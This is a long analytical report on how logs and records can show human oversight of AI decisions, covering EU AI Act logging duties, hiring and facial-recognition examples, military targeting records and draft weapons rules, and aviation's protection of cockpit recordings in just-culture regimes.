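It isn't possible to say exactly what a minimal compliant log of this decision would hold. Mahale notes that the Act sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes a tool for finding gaps in compliance, uses its own list of necessary fields. With invented entries, they might look like this:

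| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| AI system | Ranking program, version 4.2 |
| Time | 6 March 2028, 10:14:07 |
| Input reference | Application 217 |
| Output | 41 out of 100; recommendation: reject |
| Operator | Recruiter 12 |
| Risk flags | None |

A reviewer who asked the four questions would get these answers:

| Question | Does the log answer it? |
|---|---|
| What did the machine do? | Mostly. It holds the score and the version, but not how the program arrived at the score. |
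| What did the person do? | Barely. It identifies the recruiter's account but not the recruiter's decision. |
| What was the person shown, and what could the person have done? | No. The recruiter may have seen the whole CV or only a red label, and may or may not have been able to change the score. |
| Did the person exercise judgement? | No. |

So a log could comply with the Act and still not show that any oversight took place. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that keeping a log "is not the same duty as Article 14". It also cites a security standard from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, that requires logs of security-critical actions to include who approved the action, when, with what parameters and with what outcome. Following this standard would at least add the recruiter's decision to the log, but the log would then contain little more than the single line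 in the drone case.

Logging more events would help. If the log showed that the recruiter confirmed the rejection two seconds after the score appeared and never opened the CV, the reviewer could be fairly sure that nobody had considered this applicant. The reviewer would still need to check that the recruiter had not read the CV earlier, on paper or in another program.

A long series of entries would show how often the recruiters departed from the ranking, but not how often they should have. The company learns how well the people it hired do the job, but almost nothing about the people it rejected. If the program wrongly gives low scores to applicants with gaps in their careers and the recruiters never notice, the company's later experience won't reveal the mistake. Armed forces have a similar problem with targets that operators reject, because nobody may ever check what those targets were.

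Even the answer to the first question becomes less certain when an AI agent takes several steps to reach a decision, such as reading a CV, searching for the applicant online and then running a scoring tool. Mahale built an artificial chain of four steps, in which two had no influence on the outcome and one, which retrieved information, was decisive. To measure each step's influence, Mahale redrew its action at random and calculated how much the outcome changed on average.

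The answer depended on whether the later steps were rerun with new random draws or with those from the original run. With new draws, one of the irrelevant steps got exactly the same score as the decisive one. With the original draws, the irrelevant steps correctly scored zero, but the decisive step also scored zero in about one run in ten, because its direct and indirect effects cancelled out. An investigator would need the original draws to tell which case applied, and a log of inputs and outputs doesn't contain them. Mahale hasn't tried this on a system in real use, so it is unclear how often the problem would matter.

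### Two people and a face match

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification. Suppose a camera at a ferry port compares passengers' faces with a watchlist and reports a match. At a minimum, the log has to contain:

- the start and end of each period of use;
- the database that the system searched;
- the input data that led to the match, in this case the passenger's image;
- the identities of the people who verified the result.

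Article 14 also bars the deployer from acting on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

This list is better than the general duty because a reviewer at least knows whom to ask. But it doesn't include the verifiers' verdicts, when they gave them or what was on their screens. The log would show the same two names whether both people compared the photographs carefully or one just clicked after seeing the other's answer. The system also doesn't have to keep images that produced no match, so an auditor can't use this minimum record to look for people the system missed.

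The two verifiers let far fewer false matches through if they work separately. Suppose each wrongly accepts 20% of false matches. If they decide independently, 4% of false matches will get past both. If the second verifier instead copies the first one's verdict half the time, 12% will. To tell these situations apart, an auditor would need to know both verdicts, when each was given, and whether the second verifier could see the first one's verdict.

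The two-person rule also doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These authorities are probably the main users of remote biometric identification, so the exception could cover most cases. There would then be less to log, and the Act doesn't make clear whom the log would have to identify, because Article 12 refers to the people who carry out the two-person check.

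These rules don't cover a passport gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo. The Act calls this biometric verification, since the gate only confirms that the traveller is who they claim to be.

When police use the technology on recorded material to find a suspect, they must normally get authorisation in advance or within 48 hours, either from a judicial authority or from an administrative one whose decisions are binding and subject to judicial review. They may not take a decision that harms someone legally on the basis of the match alone, and they must document each use in the police file. That file may be better evidence of judgement than the log, because an officer can use it to explain what else pointed to the suspect. But the officer may write that explanation after the event, with the same incentive to justify the decision as the drone operator facing an inquiry.

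### The interaction-trace gap

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, times and errors aren't enough for compliance when people and AI share consequential work. Many serious failures, on this view, come from the way the work passes between them, for example when it is unclear who is supposed to decide. The paper calls the missing information the interaction-trace gap and proposes a minimum record with six elements. In the hiring case, they might look like this:

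| Element | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Authority transitions | The program passes application 217 to recruiter 12 for a decision |
| Declared and observed role of the system | Declared: advice. Observed: recruiters followed it in 396 of 400 cases |
| Oversight checkpoints | The recruiter has to confirm each rejection, and did so after 90 seconds |
| Repair episodes | The recruiter corrected a date that the program had misread, and the score rose from 41 to 58 |
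| Grounding signals (signs that person and system share an understanding of the task) | The recruiter opened the explanation of the score |
| Final decision ownership | Recruiter 12 |

This record would show much more clearly than the earlier log what the person did. A correction like the one to the misread date is also some of the best evidence of judgement a log can provide, because the recruiter had to compare the program's version with the CV to notice the error. However, an empty entry wouldn't show carelessness, because even a careful recruiter has nothing to correct in an application with no errors.

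Comparing declared and observed roles can help show when a program's label is misleading. If recruiters follow a program in 99% of cases, it may be misleading to call it advisory. But they may also follow it because it is usually right, and as with the drone operator's unbroken run of approvals, an auditor can't tell without independently checking the recommendations. None of the six elements is a copy of the screen, so the record would leave out much of what the person was shown.

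The paper illustrates the proposal with a made-up hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case in which an airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer they could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal held the airline responsible. These examples show how the record might help someone reconstruct a dispute, but they don't test whether it would lead to better oversight.

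It is also doubtful that Article 12 requires this much. The best argument that it does is that the logs have to help deployers monitor the system in line with its instructions, which must describe the oversight measures. But the article mentions oversight only in the rules on biometric identification. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) relies on Article 14 instead. It accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty, but argues that a record with too little detail to settle whether oversight was possible for a particular decision can't be evidence that it was. It adds that even a good record is only evidence, and that keeping one doesn't fulfil the duty of oversight.

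This reading is more convincing, but it leaves a gap in the law because Article 14 doesn't require anyone to keep the evidence. A deployer that wants to be able to prove oversight will have to record more than the Act clearly demands. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns small companies that an organisational chart is not enough. It recommends documenting the named reviewer, what that person may decide, what should make them intervene, whom they should alert, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Most of this describes oversight arrangements in advance, so it would help an auditor judge whether the recruiter had a fair chance to intervene, but not whether they did.

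### Draft standards

Technical standards could settle much of the uncertainty about the contents of a log, and two drafts matter most. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are developing prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. According to Mahale, the public could comment on the draft until 20 August 2026. ISO/IEC 24970, from the international standards bodies, deals specifically with logging events in AI systems and was at the formal draft stage in 2025.

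Once the EU lists a European standard in its Official Journal as a harmonised standard, authorities presume that a system built to it complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. A draft doesn't create that presumption, and neither does an international standard unless the European standards bodies adopt it and the EU lists it. A provider can still use a draft or an unlisted international standard as guidance, but has to show for itself that its logs are adequate.

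Because prEN 18229-1 covers both logging and oversight, it would be the natural place to require that logs record what the overseer saw and decided. If it only standardises the format of machine events, companies will have a clear way to comply, but auditors will still lack most of what they need to know about the overseer. The delay to the Act gives the drafters until December 2027, but companies need the standard well before then to build their systems around it.

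### The case against fuller logs

Collecting better evidence of a recruiter's oversight means monitoring the recruiter more closely. To show whether the recruiter examined application 217, a log might have to store which documents they opened, how long they looked at each one and how often they disagreed with the program. A manager could use the same data to rank recruiters by speed, which would encourage the hurried approvals that the log was supposed to reveal.

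*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that rich logs create privacy and surveillance risks, and argues against keeping everything. It recommends limiting what the data may be used for, who can access it and how long it is kept, and having a way to extract only the evidence that a dispute requires. This resembles the airlines' use of a gatekeeper.

The Act gives overseers little protection of this kind. Employers must tell workers before subjecting them to a high-risk system, but a recruiter who supervises the system may not count as subject to it. Data protection law still applies. The Act also allows countries and collective agreements to give workers stronger rights, so a union could negotiate limits much as pilots' unions did. An employer that used AI to score its recruiters from the logs would probably be deploying a second high-risk system, since Annex III also covers AI that evaluates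 workers' performance.

Cost is a weaker objection to logging events, because a few lines of text per decision are cheap to store. People's time is much more expensive, and a recruiter who had to spend one minute typing a reason for each of 400 decisions would need nearly seven hours. Some of the reasons would be useful, but many would probably be no more than "not suitable", just as two self-driving car companies described all their drivers' interventions as "operator takeover".

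Requiring a person to approve everything can be even less useful. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending an agent's every action to a human reviewer would satisfy the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, a reviewer working eight hours without a break has about 14 seconds for each, yet the log of 2,000 approvals would look like thorough oversight. This may not satisfy even the letter of Article 14, which requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, because nobody could do that for long at such a pace. The paper instead proposes pausing the agent only before risky actions, showing the reviewer the steps that led there, and logging the decision. This gives the reviewer time to think, but software decides which actions a person sees, so an auditor would also have to check the ones it let through.

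One compromise would be to log basic events for every decision and keep detailed records, such as copies of the screen, for a random sample. *ComplianceAtlas* treats logging only a sample of decisions as a compliance gap, so a company would need both parts. The sample would show how the recruiters usually work without the company filming them all day. It would help an individual applicant much less, because the disputed decision would usually have no detailed record.

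### Military and dual-use systems

The Act would not cover the drone in the truck case. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy). The exclusion applies whether the user is an army or a private contractor.

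artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* reproduces the lawmakers' reasons. National security remains the responsibility of each member state under the EU's founding treaty, and the recital regards public international law as the more appropriate framework for AI in military activities, including the use of lethal force. That would be more reassuring if international law contained a logging duty of its own for such systems. The laws of war do restrict attacks, but governments haven't agreed to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons, let alone on their records.

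Systems with both military and civilian uses are harder to classify. The words "exclusively" and "in so far" in Article 2(3) mean that the answer depends on the purpose, and the recital explains how this should work:

| Situation | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company sells image-recognition software to both police and armed forces | Yes. The provider must make the product comply, but the armed forces' own military use remains excluded. |
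| An army lends its surveillance software to the police to search for a suspect | Yes, for the police search, even if the loan is temporary. The police must ensure compliance. |
| An army buys a civilian program and uses it to find targets | No, not for that use, with or without modification. |

The recital isn't binding, but it fits the wording of the article. The line between national security, which the Act excludes, and public security, which it covers, is less clear. According to Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, this distinction will probably cause legal uncertainty, and other laws may limit the exclusion. If an intelligence service and a police force both use the camera at the ferry port to look for a suspected terrorist, the police may have to log who verified a match while the intelligence service doesn't.

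The Act's main practical effect on weapons may come through products sold to both civilian and military buyers. A provider that must build logging and a stop function into the police version of its software has little reason to remove them from the army version. The army would then get a basic event log at almost no extra cost, but the Act wouldn't require it to switch the log on, keep it for six months or show it to anyone.

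## What armed forces already record about weapons engagements

Armed forces store a lot of data about their attacks, mostly to assess damage, train crews and plan the next mission. Few rules require them to keep evidence of how a person supervised the weapon. Under several sets of military principles, AI should be "traceable" or "auditable", but these words mostly refer to how engineers built the software rather than to records of human supervision.

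### The Pentagon's directive

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and, as of March 2026, had last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 2023 version requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

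This doesn't mean a person must control the weapon by hand. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) cite a congressional analyst's example in which a person assesses the area and decides to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. A record of that judgement would have to begin well before the launch, with what the commander knew about the area.

The directive's design requirements also include a console that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The directive does not list what a weapon must store about each engagement, so on this point Human Rights Watch (2023) had good reason to call it an inadequate response to concerns about accountability.

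Autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive this for an urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, generally don't need these approvals. The drone in the truck case could belong to either group. If it does nothing when the timer reaches zero, the operator selects the target and the drone is probably semi-autonomous. If it fires at zero, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", which is the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. The one-line file doesn't show what would have happened at zero, so the reviewer can't tell whether to ask for the approvals.

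*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that officials still apply this definition to drones and munitions but not to the software that combines sensor data and picks targets for them. If so, the program that chose the truck could run without the directive's tests and approvals whenever it is on a separate computer. CSIS wants American forces to adopt autonomy faster, so it isn't arguing for a wider definition out of hostility to these weapons.

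The text may already have changed. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update by 3 September and a review every year after that. A reviewer will have to check which version applied on the day of an attack. The memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it. The definition doesn't mention keeping the data for a later audit.

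According to Basumallik and colleagues, Congress also requires the Pentagon to brief its oversight committees within 30 days of changing the directive and to report annually through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The Pentagon must also notify the committees within 30 days of each waiver, giving the reason and expected duration. These requirements cover decisions to approve and field a weapon, but not decisions to fire one.

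### What "traceable" means

Most of the international texts are declarations, which a government can ignore without breaking the law:

| Text | Force | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon AI ethical principles (2020) | Department policy, which the 2023 directive applies to weapons | Auditable methods, data sources and design documents |
| NATO principles of responsible use (2021) | Political commitment | AI that is understandable and transparent, including through review methods, sources and procedures |
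| Political Declaration on military AI (2023), which more than 50 governments have endorsed | Not legally binding | Methods, data sources, design procedures and documents that a force's own staff can audit |
| Guiding principles of the UN weapons convention (2019) | Not legally binding | People remain responsible, because accountability can't pass to a machine |

A force that followed all four could show the reviewer of the truck case which images engineers had used to train the software, who had tested it, and how often it had mistaken pipes for rockets, but it might have nothing to show about this operator and this truck.

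Working drafts from the UN talks listed traceability among the properties that autonomous weapons should have, and a treaty could have turned it into a duty to keep particular records. At the review conference in November 2026, however, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Governments agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its contents and legal status open (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The convention has 128 member states (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*), and any of them could block a recording duty under the consensus rule.

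The laws of war bind armed forces and make commanders responsible for preventing and punishing violations, but they let each force decide which data it needs for this.

### Proposals in Congress

The closest thing to a legal definition of an engagement record is in a U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June 2026. It would require autonomous weapons to keep "relevant target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions". The records would have to be good enough for someone to check afterwards whether people had been able to exercise responsibility over the use of force. The bill doesn't clearly cover what was on the operator's screen, and the duty to keep records applies only "to the maximum extent practicable".

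The bill would also create a central store of incident reports, modelled on aviation's safety reporting systems. Staff would have to report cases where the software selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody attacked it. If the operator had noticed that the truck was carrying pipes and pressed reject, staff could therefore have reported the mistaken nomination as a near miss. As with California's disengagement reports, though, staff could report only errors that somebody noticed.

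A Senate committee put a similar framework into its draft of the annual defence bill. The summary in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) mentions records of target selection data and logic, but not of the operator's actions. If the bill also leaves those out, a force could comply without recording what the operator did.

The House draft does more to identify the people involved, calling for procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the draft would also extend the Pentagon's guidelines to AI that recommends targets, which might close the gap that CSIS describes. Combining the two drafts would produce a better record than either alone, but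 it would still lack a copy of what the operator's screen showed.

None of this was law in July 2026. The U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) stalled on 14 July, when a motion to advance it towards debate got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 needed. An expert quoted by Small Wars Journal considered the provision a step forward but warned that, without ways to hold people accountable, it might preserve only the appearance of human control.

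### What forces record in practice

Armed forces don't publish full lists of what their weapons record. Most public knowledge comes from investigations of attacks that went wrong, which is a skewed sample, but it shows what investigators could get when they tried:

| Recording | What it typically holds |
|---|---|
| Weapon video | The view from a targeting camera or gunsight, sometimes with aiming marks and sound |
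| Mission data | The aircraft's position, the state of its weapons and the time of release |
| Air defence recordings | Radar tracks, identification signals and some console inputs |
| Voice and chat logs | Radio calls, intercom conversations and typed messages between crews, analysts and commanders |
| Strike paperwork | The target file, the estimate of civilian harm, the approvals and the damage assessment |

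Air defence systems have produced some of the best records of what the machine did. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, and several people in the control room believed it was. The tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system showed that the system had correctly recorded it climbing throughout. The tapes did not show why the crew made this mistake. The Navy's investigators inferred from other evidence, including interviews, that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data had probably played a large part.

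Investigators can learn more about how people reasoned from voice and chat logs. In February 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan after a Predator drone crew had followed them for hours. The attack killed as many as 23 civilians. Video analysts in Florida had reported seeing children, and the Predator crew had doubted this aloud. By the time of the attack, the description had changed to adolescents. The Army's investigators could trace how the warning weakened only because the decision involved several people in different places, who had discussed the vehicles by radio and chat.

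Video is the most familiar recording, and it can easily mislead. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, found that the video showed a child about two minutes before the launch, but said the child was far from obvious to anyone not looking for one. Said could replay the video knowing what to look for, while the crew had to interpret it live.

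Recordings also go missing. In *The Civilian Casualty Files* (2021), the New York Times examined 1,311 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria. Some strikes had only seconds of video from before the attack. Others had none because equipment had failed, no aircraft had recorded the strike, or the unit hadn't kept the footage as required. Officials sometimes rejected an allegation for lack of footage, which gives a force an incentive to record less so that it confirms fewer allegations. An auditor should report missing video as a record-keeping failure, not treat it as evidence that the attack was sound.

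### The screen and the rejected targets

Published investigations rarely include a recording of the operator's whole screen. The camera feed is often kept because the force already streams and stores it for intelligence. The arrangement of windows, the zoom level, the warnings and the software's label are more likely to be lost, probably because several programs produce them and nobody has a reason to save the combined picture.

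Screen recordings take up too little storage for that to be a good reason not to keep them. At 5 megabits per second, a one-minute recording takes up about 37.5 megabytes, so 10,000 of them would fit on an ordinary laptop's drive. Getting the recordings back from a unit in the field may be much harder than storing them.

Rejected recommendations tend to go unrecorded. Armed forces keep a file on a strike because someone has to authorise it, assess the damage and perhaps answer for it. When an operator rejects a recommendation, nothing happens that needs explaining. But without a record of rejections, an auditor can't estimate how many of the software's errors the operators catch.

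Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and operators approve 900. Independent analysts then re-examine 50 of the approvals and all 100 rejections. They find that 3 of the 50 approved targets were unsound, as were 80 of the rejected ones. That suggests about 54 of the 900 approvals were unsound, so the operators caught 80 of roughly 134 unsound nominations, or 60%. The operators also rejected 20 sound targets. With only the approvals, the analysts would know that some unsound targets had been approved, but not what share of the unsound nominations the operators had caught.

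The estimate is rough. With 3 errors in a sample of 50, the true error rate among approvals could plausibly be from about 1% to 17%, so the share of bad nominations caught could be from 35% to 88%. A useful audit would need a larger sample and analysts who could find out what the targets really were.

### Flight recorders for robots

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot and autonomous system carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder. The recorder would continuously store timestamped sensor data and relevant parts of the machine's internal state, so that investigators could find out why the machine did something harmful. The proposal was mainly about civilian robots, such as driverless cars and machines that help people at home.

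An ethical black box would improve greatly on most existing records of an AI system's decisions. On a weapon, it could preserve the score, the candidates the software did not select and the threshold it used. But the box is designed to record the robot, so if the operator sits at a console hundreds of kilometres away, it might register that an approval arrived without storing anything about how the operator decided. A remotely operated weapon therefore needs a second recorder at the console, as Altmann's list of contents implies, with its clock synchronised to the first.

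*Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (2021), by Falco and colleagues including Winfield and Jirotka, made recorders part of a broader system for highly automated machines. It proposed a risk assessment before use, an audit trail during operation, and checks that the machine complies with the law where it operates. Independent auditors would examine all three. Independent auditing matters because a recorder has little effect if nobody outside the organisation reads its data. It is also the hardest part to apply to weapons, because the force may refuse to let outsiders see that data.

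More recent work on weapons has concentrated on the software. CSIS recommends systematic analysis after each mission and mentions tools that trace how a model reached a decision. Such analysis would help commanders learn where the software fails, but, like the black box, it would explain the software's recommendation better than a person's approval of it. Kelly's bill is unusual in listing both the operator's actions and the machine's logic.

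### A fuller record of the truck

With the best parts of the civilian systems, the single line about the truck could become the record below. The entries are invented, and "none" marks a field that no civilian system covered so far routinely supplies:

| Field | Entry | Civilian source |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Image displayed 19:42:07.0; approval 19:42:16.0; launch 19:42:17.8; clocks within 0.1 seconds | Trading order records |
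| System version | Recognition software 3.1; nomination threshold 0.80; name of the officer who approved the release | Trading firms' records of software changes |
| Recommendation and confidence | "Rocket launcher", 0.87; eight other vehicles detected but not nominated | Tesla's crash snapshot, for the detections |
| Screen state | Recording of the full display, including the cropped image and the timer | None |
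| Options offered | Approve, reject, zoom, second camera; no launch if the timer reaches zero | None |
| Operator action | Opened the second camera after 3.2 seconds; pressed approve after 9.0 seconds | Flight data recorder, for control inputs |
| Reason | Typed 40 seconds after launch: "tubes visible on truck bed" | Control tower log at Reagan National Airport, until 2023 |
| Outcome: physical effect | Missile hit the truck at 19:42:41 | Flight data recorder, for the aircraft's response |
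| Outcome: what the target was | Not established | None |

Some of the matches are inexact. Tesla's snapshot exists only after a serious crash, whereas the truck's record would have to exist for every nomination. The supervisors' log at Reagan National Airport covered decisions about staffing, not individual aircraft. Cockpit voice recorders can also capture pilots' reasons, but only when the pilots happen to say them aloud.

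Two of the fields marked "none" concern what the person was shown and could have done. Civilian investigators can often manage without a copy of the screen because they can examine an identical cockpit or rerun the same trading software. A cropped image of one truck at dusk is harder to recreate, so the weapon's record has to preserve it.

The target's identity is missing for a different reason. After a plane crash or a mistaken trade, people generally know that something went wrong, but a missile strike that destroys a truck full of pipes can look like a success. To find out what was hit, someone has to inspect the wreckage, talk to witnesses or find other evidence, and this may take until months after the force has closed the file. The record therefore needs a field that someone can fill in later without altering the original entries.

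The screen recording also makes the other fields more useful. A reason typed after the launch is weak evidence on its own, but the reviewer can check it against the saved images. If the second camera clearly showed tubes, the reason is credible, even if the tubes turned out to be pipes. If both images were too blurred to show what was on the truck bed, the operator probably relied on the software's label.

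Typing the reason before launch would have made it better evidence, but it would have taken up much of the 20 seconds. A force could instead ask the operator to say a few words aloud while examining the image, much as pilots call out changes. This takes almost no extra time, though operators would probably settle into stock phrases. A reviewer who heard "tubes visible" in 300 consecutive recordings would have to check the images to find out how many showed tubes.

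## Protected safety data and criminal responsibility

People report mistakes more readily, and object less to recording, when nobody can use the information against them. Airline pilots accepted cockpit recorders and the monitoring of routine flights on roughly those terms. But if an attack kills civilians unlawfully, the state must investigate and may have to prosecute, and its best evidence could be data that a force promised to use only for safety. In the truck case, the screen recording might help engineers redesign the console, but it might also help a prosecutor prove that the operator never looked at the truck.

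### Just culture

Civil aviation's compromise is called just culture. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), it means that nobody punishes front-line staff for acts or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts remain punishable. Pilots, controllers, engineers and others must report dangerous events within 72 hours. In return, the regulation limits what other people can do with the reports:

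- Employers may not penalise staff because of a report that they filed or that mentions them.
- Authorities may not use a report against those people in disciplinary or administrative proceedings.
- The state may not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach that it knows about only from a report, unless national criminal law provides otherwise.

These protections don't cover wilful misconduct. They also don't apply if someone caused foreseeable harm or seriously endangered safety through a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and a profound failure of professional care. According to the preamble, a person who deliberately fails to file a required report also loses protection. Victims can still sue if national law allows it.

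Unlike the US Air Force's rule, this exception might cover a weapons operator who had gradually stopped reading the screen before approving targets, because it depends on what care the situation evidently required. It would probably apply to 300 approvals made without looking at the image, though it might not apply to a single hurried one.

A European Commission review five years after the regulation took effect found more and better reports, but also difficulties in applying just culture. The regulation set reporting duties as well as protections, so the increase is only weak evidence that protection makes people more candid.

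### Annex 13 and its balancing test

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, governs accident investigations. The annex protects cockpit voice and image recordings and their transcripts, whoever holds them. It also protects witness statements, medical information, air traffic recordings and the investigators' own analysis, but only when the investigators hold them. Police can therefore ask air traffic control for its original tape. Annex 13 doesn't list raw flight data among the protected records, although EU law separately restricts the use of such data.

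A state can release a protected record for purposes other than accident investigation if a designated authority, often a court, decides that the reasons for release outweigh the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones. Under ICAO's *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016), the authority first identifies the competing public interest and checks whether Annex 13 covers the record and whether another source has the same information. For a court case, it must also be satisfied that the court can't determine an important disputed fact without the record. It then weighs the two sides, considering factors such as whether the record reasonably indicates gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal intent. Even if a court gets a cockpit recording, the public may not hear it.

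If this test applied to the truck and prosecutors wanted to know whether the image had loaded before the operator pressed approve, the system's timestamps might be enough, and any recording of the operator's voice would then stay protected. If the dispute was whether the operator had noticed a child, and the operator had said so aloud, the case for releasing the recording would be strong.

ICAO has never defined "cockpit recording", so countries protect different things, according to *Protection of All Cockpit Recordings* (2023) by IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations. A New Zealand judge treated a student's video from a cockpit as an ordinary witness's recording (District Court of New Zealand, 2019). In an English case, everyone accepted that film from cameras mounted in a cockpit was protected. Rules for an engagement record would have to name each recording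 they covered.

### Ansett New Zealand Flight 703

On 9 June 1995 an Ansett New Zealand Dash 8 hit a hillside near Palmerston North, killing three passengers and a flight attendant. One leg of the landing gear had failed to extend, and the first officer was trying to lower it by hand. The accident report found that the problem had distracted both pilots, who continued their approach while working on it.

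New Zealand's pilots had long been wary of recorders. Papers Past's *Pilots object to tapes being released*, a newspaper report from 1985, describes a threat to disconnect every flight recorder if a tape went to an American court hearing a passenger's back injury claim. The Transport Accident Investigation Commission (TAIC) once recommended renegotiating a term in the Ansett pilots' contract that was meant to keep voice recorders out of the company's aircraft.

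After the crash, police wanted the cockpit voice recording to see whether the pilots had committed manslaughter, and TAIC refused to hand it over. In December 1996 a High Court judge ruled that police could get a search warrant, but that whoever issued it had to consider Annex 13 and the public interest in confidentiality. The pilots' association appealed. The New Zealand Court of Appeal held in *New Zealand Air Line Pilots' Association Inc. v Attorney-General* (1997) that Annex 13 wasn't part of New Zealand law, and that neither it nor the public interest in confidentiality limited the power to issue a warrant.

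Police then seized the tape and the transcripts. According to Flight International, some international pilots responded that they would turn off their voice recorders in New Zealand airspace.

Two years later, the New Zealand Parliament's *Transport Accident Investigation Commission Amendment Act 1999* banned search warrants for cockpit recordings and made the recordings inadmissible against flight crew in any proceedings. The High Court could still release a recording for a large damages claim, after a balancing test like ICAO's. The Act also made statements to TAIC's investigators inadmissible altogether. The head of the main American pilots' union welcomed the vote, but acknowledged in Scoop's *International Pilot Union Welcome NZ Cockpit Move* that the law didn't protect pilots from prosecution, which would have to rely on other evidence.

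The new law didn't apply to earlier accidents, so the captain of Flight 703 went on trial for manslaughter and the jury heard the recording. Bingham reported in the New Zealand Herald that the prosecution accused him of criminal negligence for failing to maintain height, and that he testified his altimeter hadn't shown how low he was. The jury acquitted him in 2001. New Zealand's no-fault accident scheme prevented the families from claiming ordinary compensation from Ansett, but a court allowed their claims for exemplary damages to proceed, according to the case summary *DH8A, Ansett, Palmerston North NZ, 1995*.

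The pilots' resistance is good evidence that they feared prosecution, but weaker evidence of how much safety information is lost when someone is prosecuted, because a threat to switch off a recorder doesn't show that anyone did so. The trial also depended partly on what the captain had been shown, and a voice recording couldn't show the jury what his altimeter read.

Although the Act was very protective, the version Parliament passed barred the use of cockpit recordings in military disciplinary proceedings only if the recordings came from non-military aircraft.

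### Two investigations of one accident

The American armed forces deal with the same conflict by investigating a serious aircraft accident twice. A safety investigation looks for the cause to prevent another accident. Its investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the force treats the resulting statements and the investigators' deliberations and conclusions as privileged. Krouse adds that safety investigators can use routine monitoring data to check whether the crew had been flying within current norms.

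A separate accident investigation produces a report for people without access to the safety report, including the families. In the Air Force, the safety investigators give the second team their factual evidence but withhold privileged material, and the second team interviews the witnesses again without promising confidentiality. Commanders and lawyers can use the evidence this team gathers for discipline or litigation.

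Section 2254 of title 10 of the U.S. Code governs this second investigation. The report must give an opinion on the cause if the evidence is good enough, but no civil or criminal court may treat that opinion as evidence. On request, the force must release unclassified tapes and other factual material early if they could be released with the final report and early disclosure wouldn't hamper the investigators or endanger national security. The Supreme Court strengthened protection for the other investigation in *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), which held that the Air Force could withhold confidential witness statements requested under the Freedom of Information Act.

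This arrangement takes time, and witnesses may remember less or speak more cautiously at the second interview. But it has let the armed forces keep a confidential channel without hiding the facts of every accident. It doesn't cover the truck, however, because the statute concerns accidents involving aircraft, and a drone that flies normally but destroys the wrong vehicle hasn't had an aircraft accident.

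### What the law of war asks

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 require states to search for people suspected of grave breaches, the most serious violations, and to try them or hand them over to another state for trial. The original list mainly covers acts against people in enemy hands, such as prisoners. Additional Protocol I of 1977, which the United States hasn't ratified, adds wilful attacks on civilians and some indiscriminate attacks that cause death or serious injury. The ICRC considers that customary law also requires every state to investigate war crimes by its own forces.

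Most mistaken attacks aren't war crimes, because a war crime also depends on the attacker's state of mind. In the 2003 trial judgment against General Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a "wilful" attack on civilians includes a reckless one but not a negligent one. The International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, which are harder to prove. An operator who honestly mistook pipes for rockets would probably have committed no war crime under either test. National law can also punish negligence. American courts-martial, for example, can convict someone of negligent dereliction of duty.

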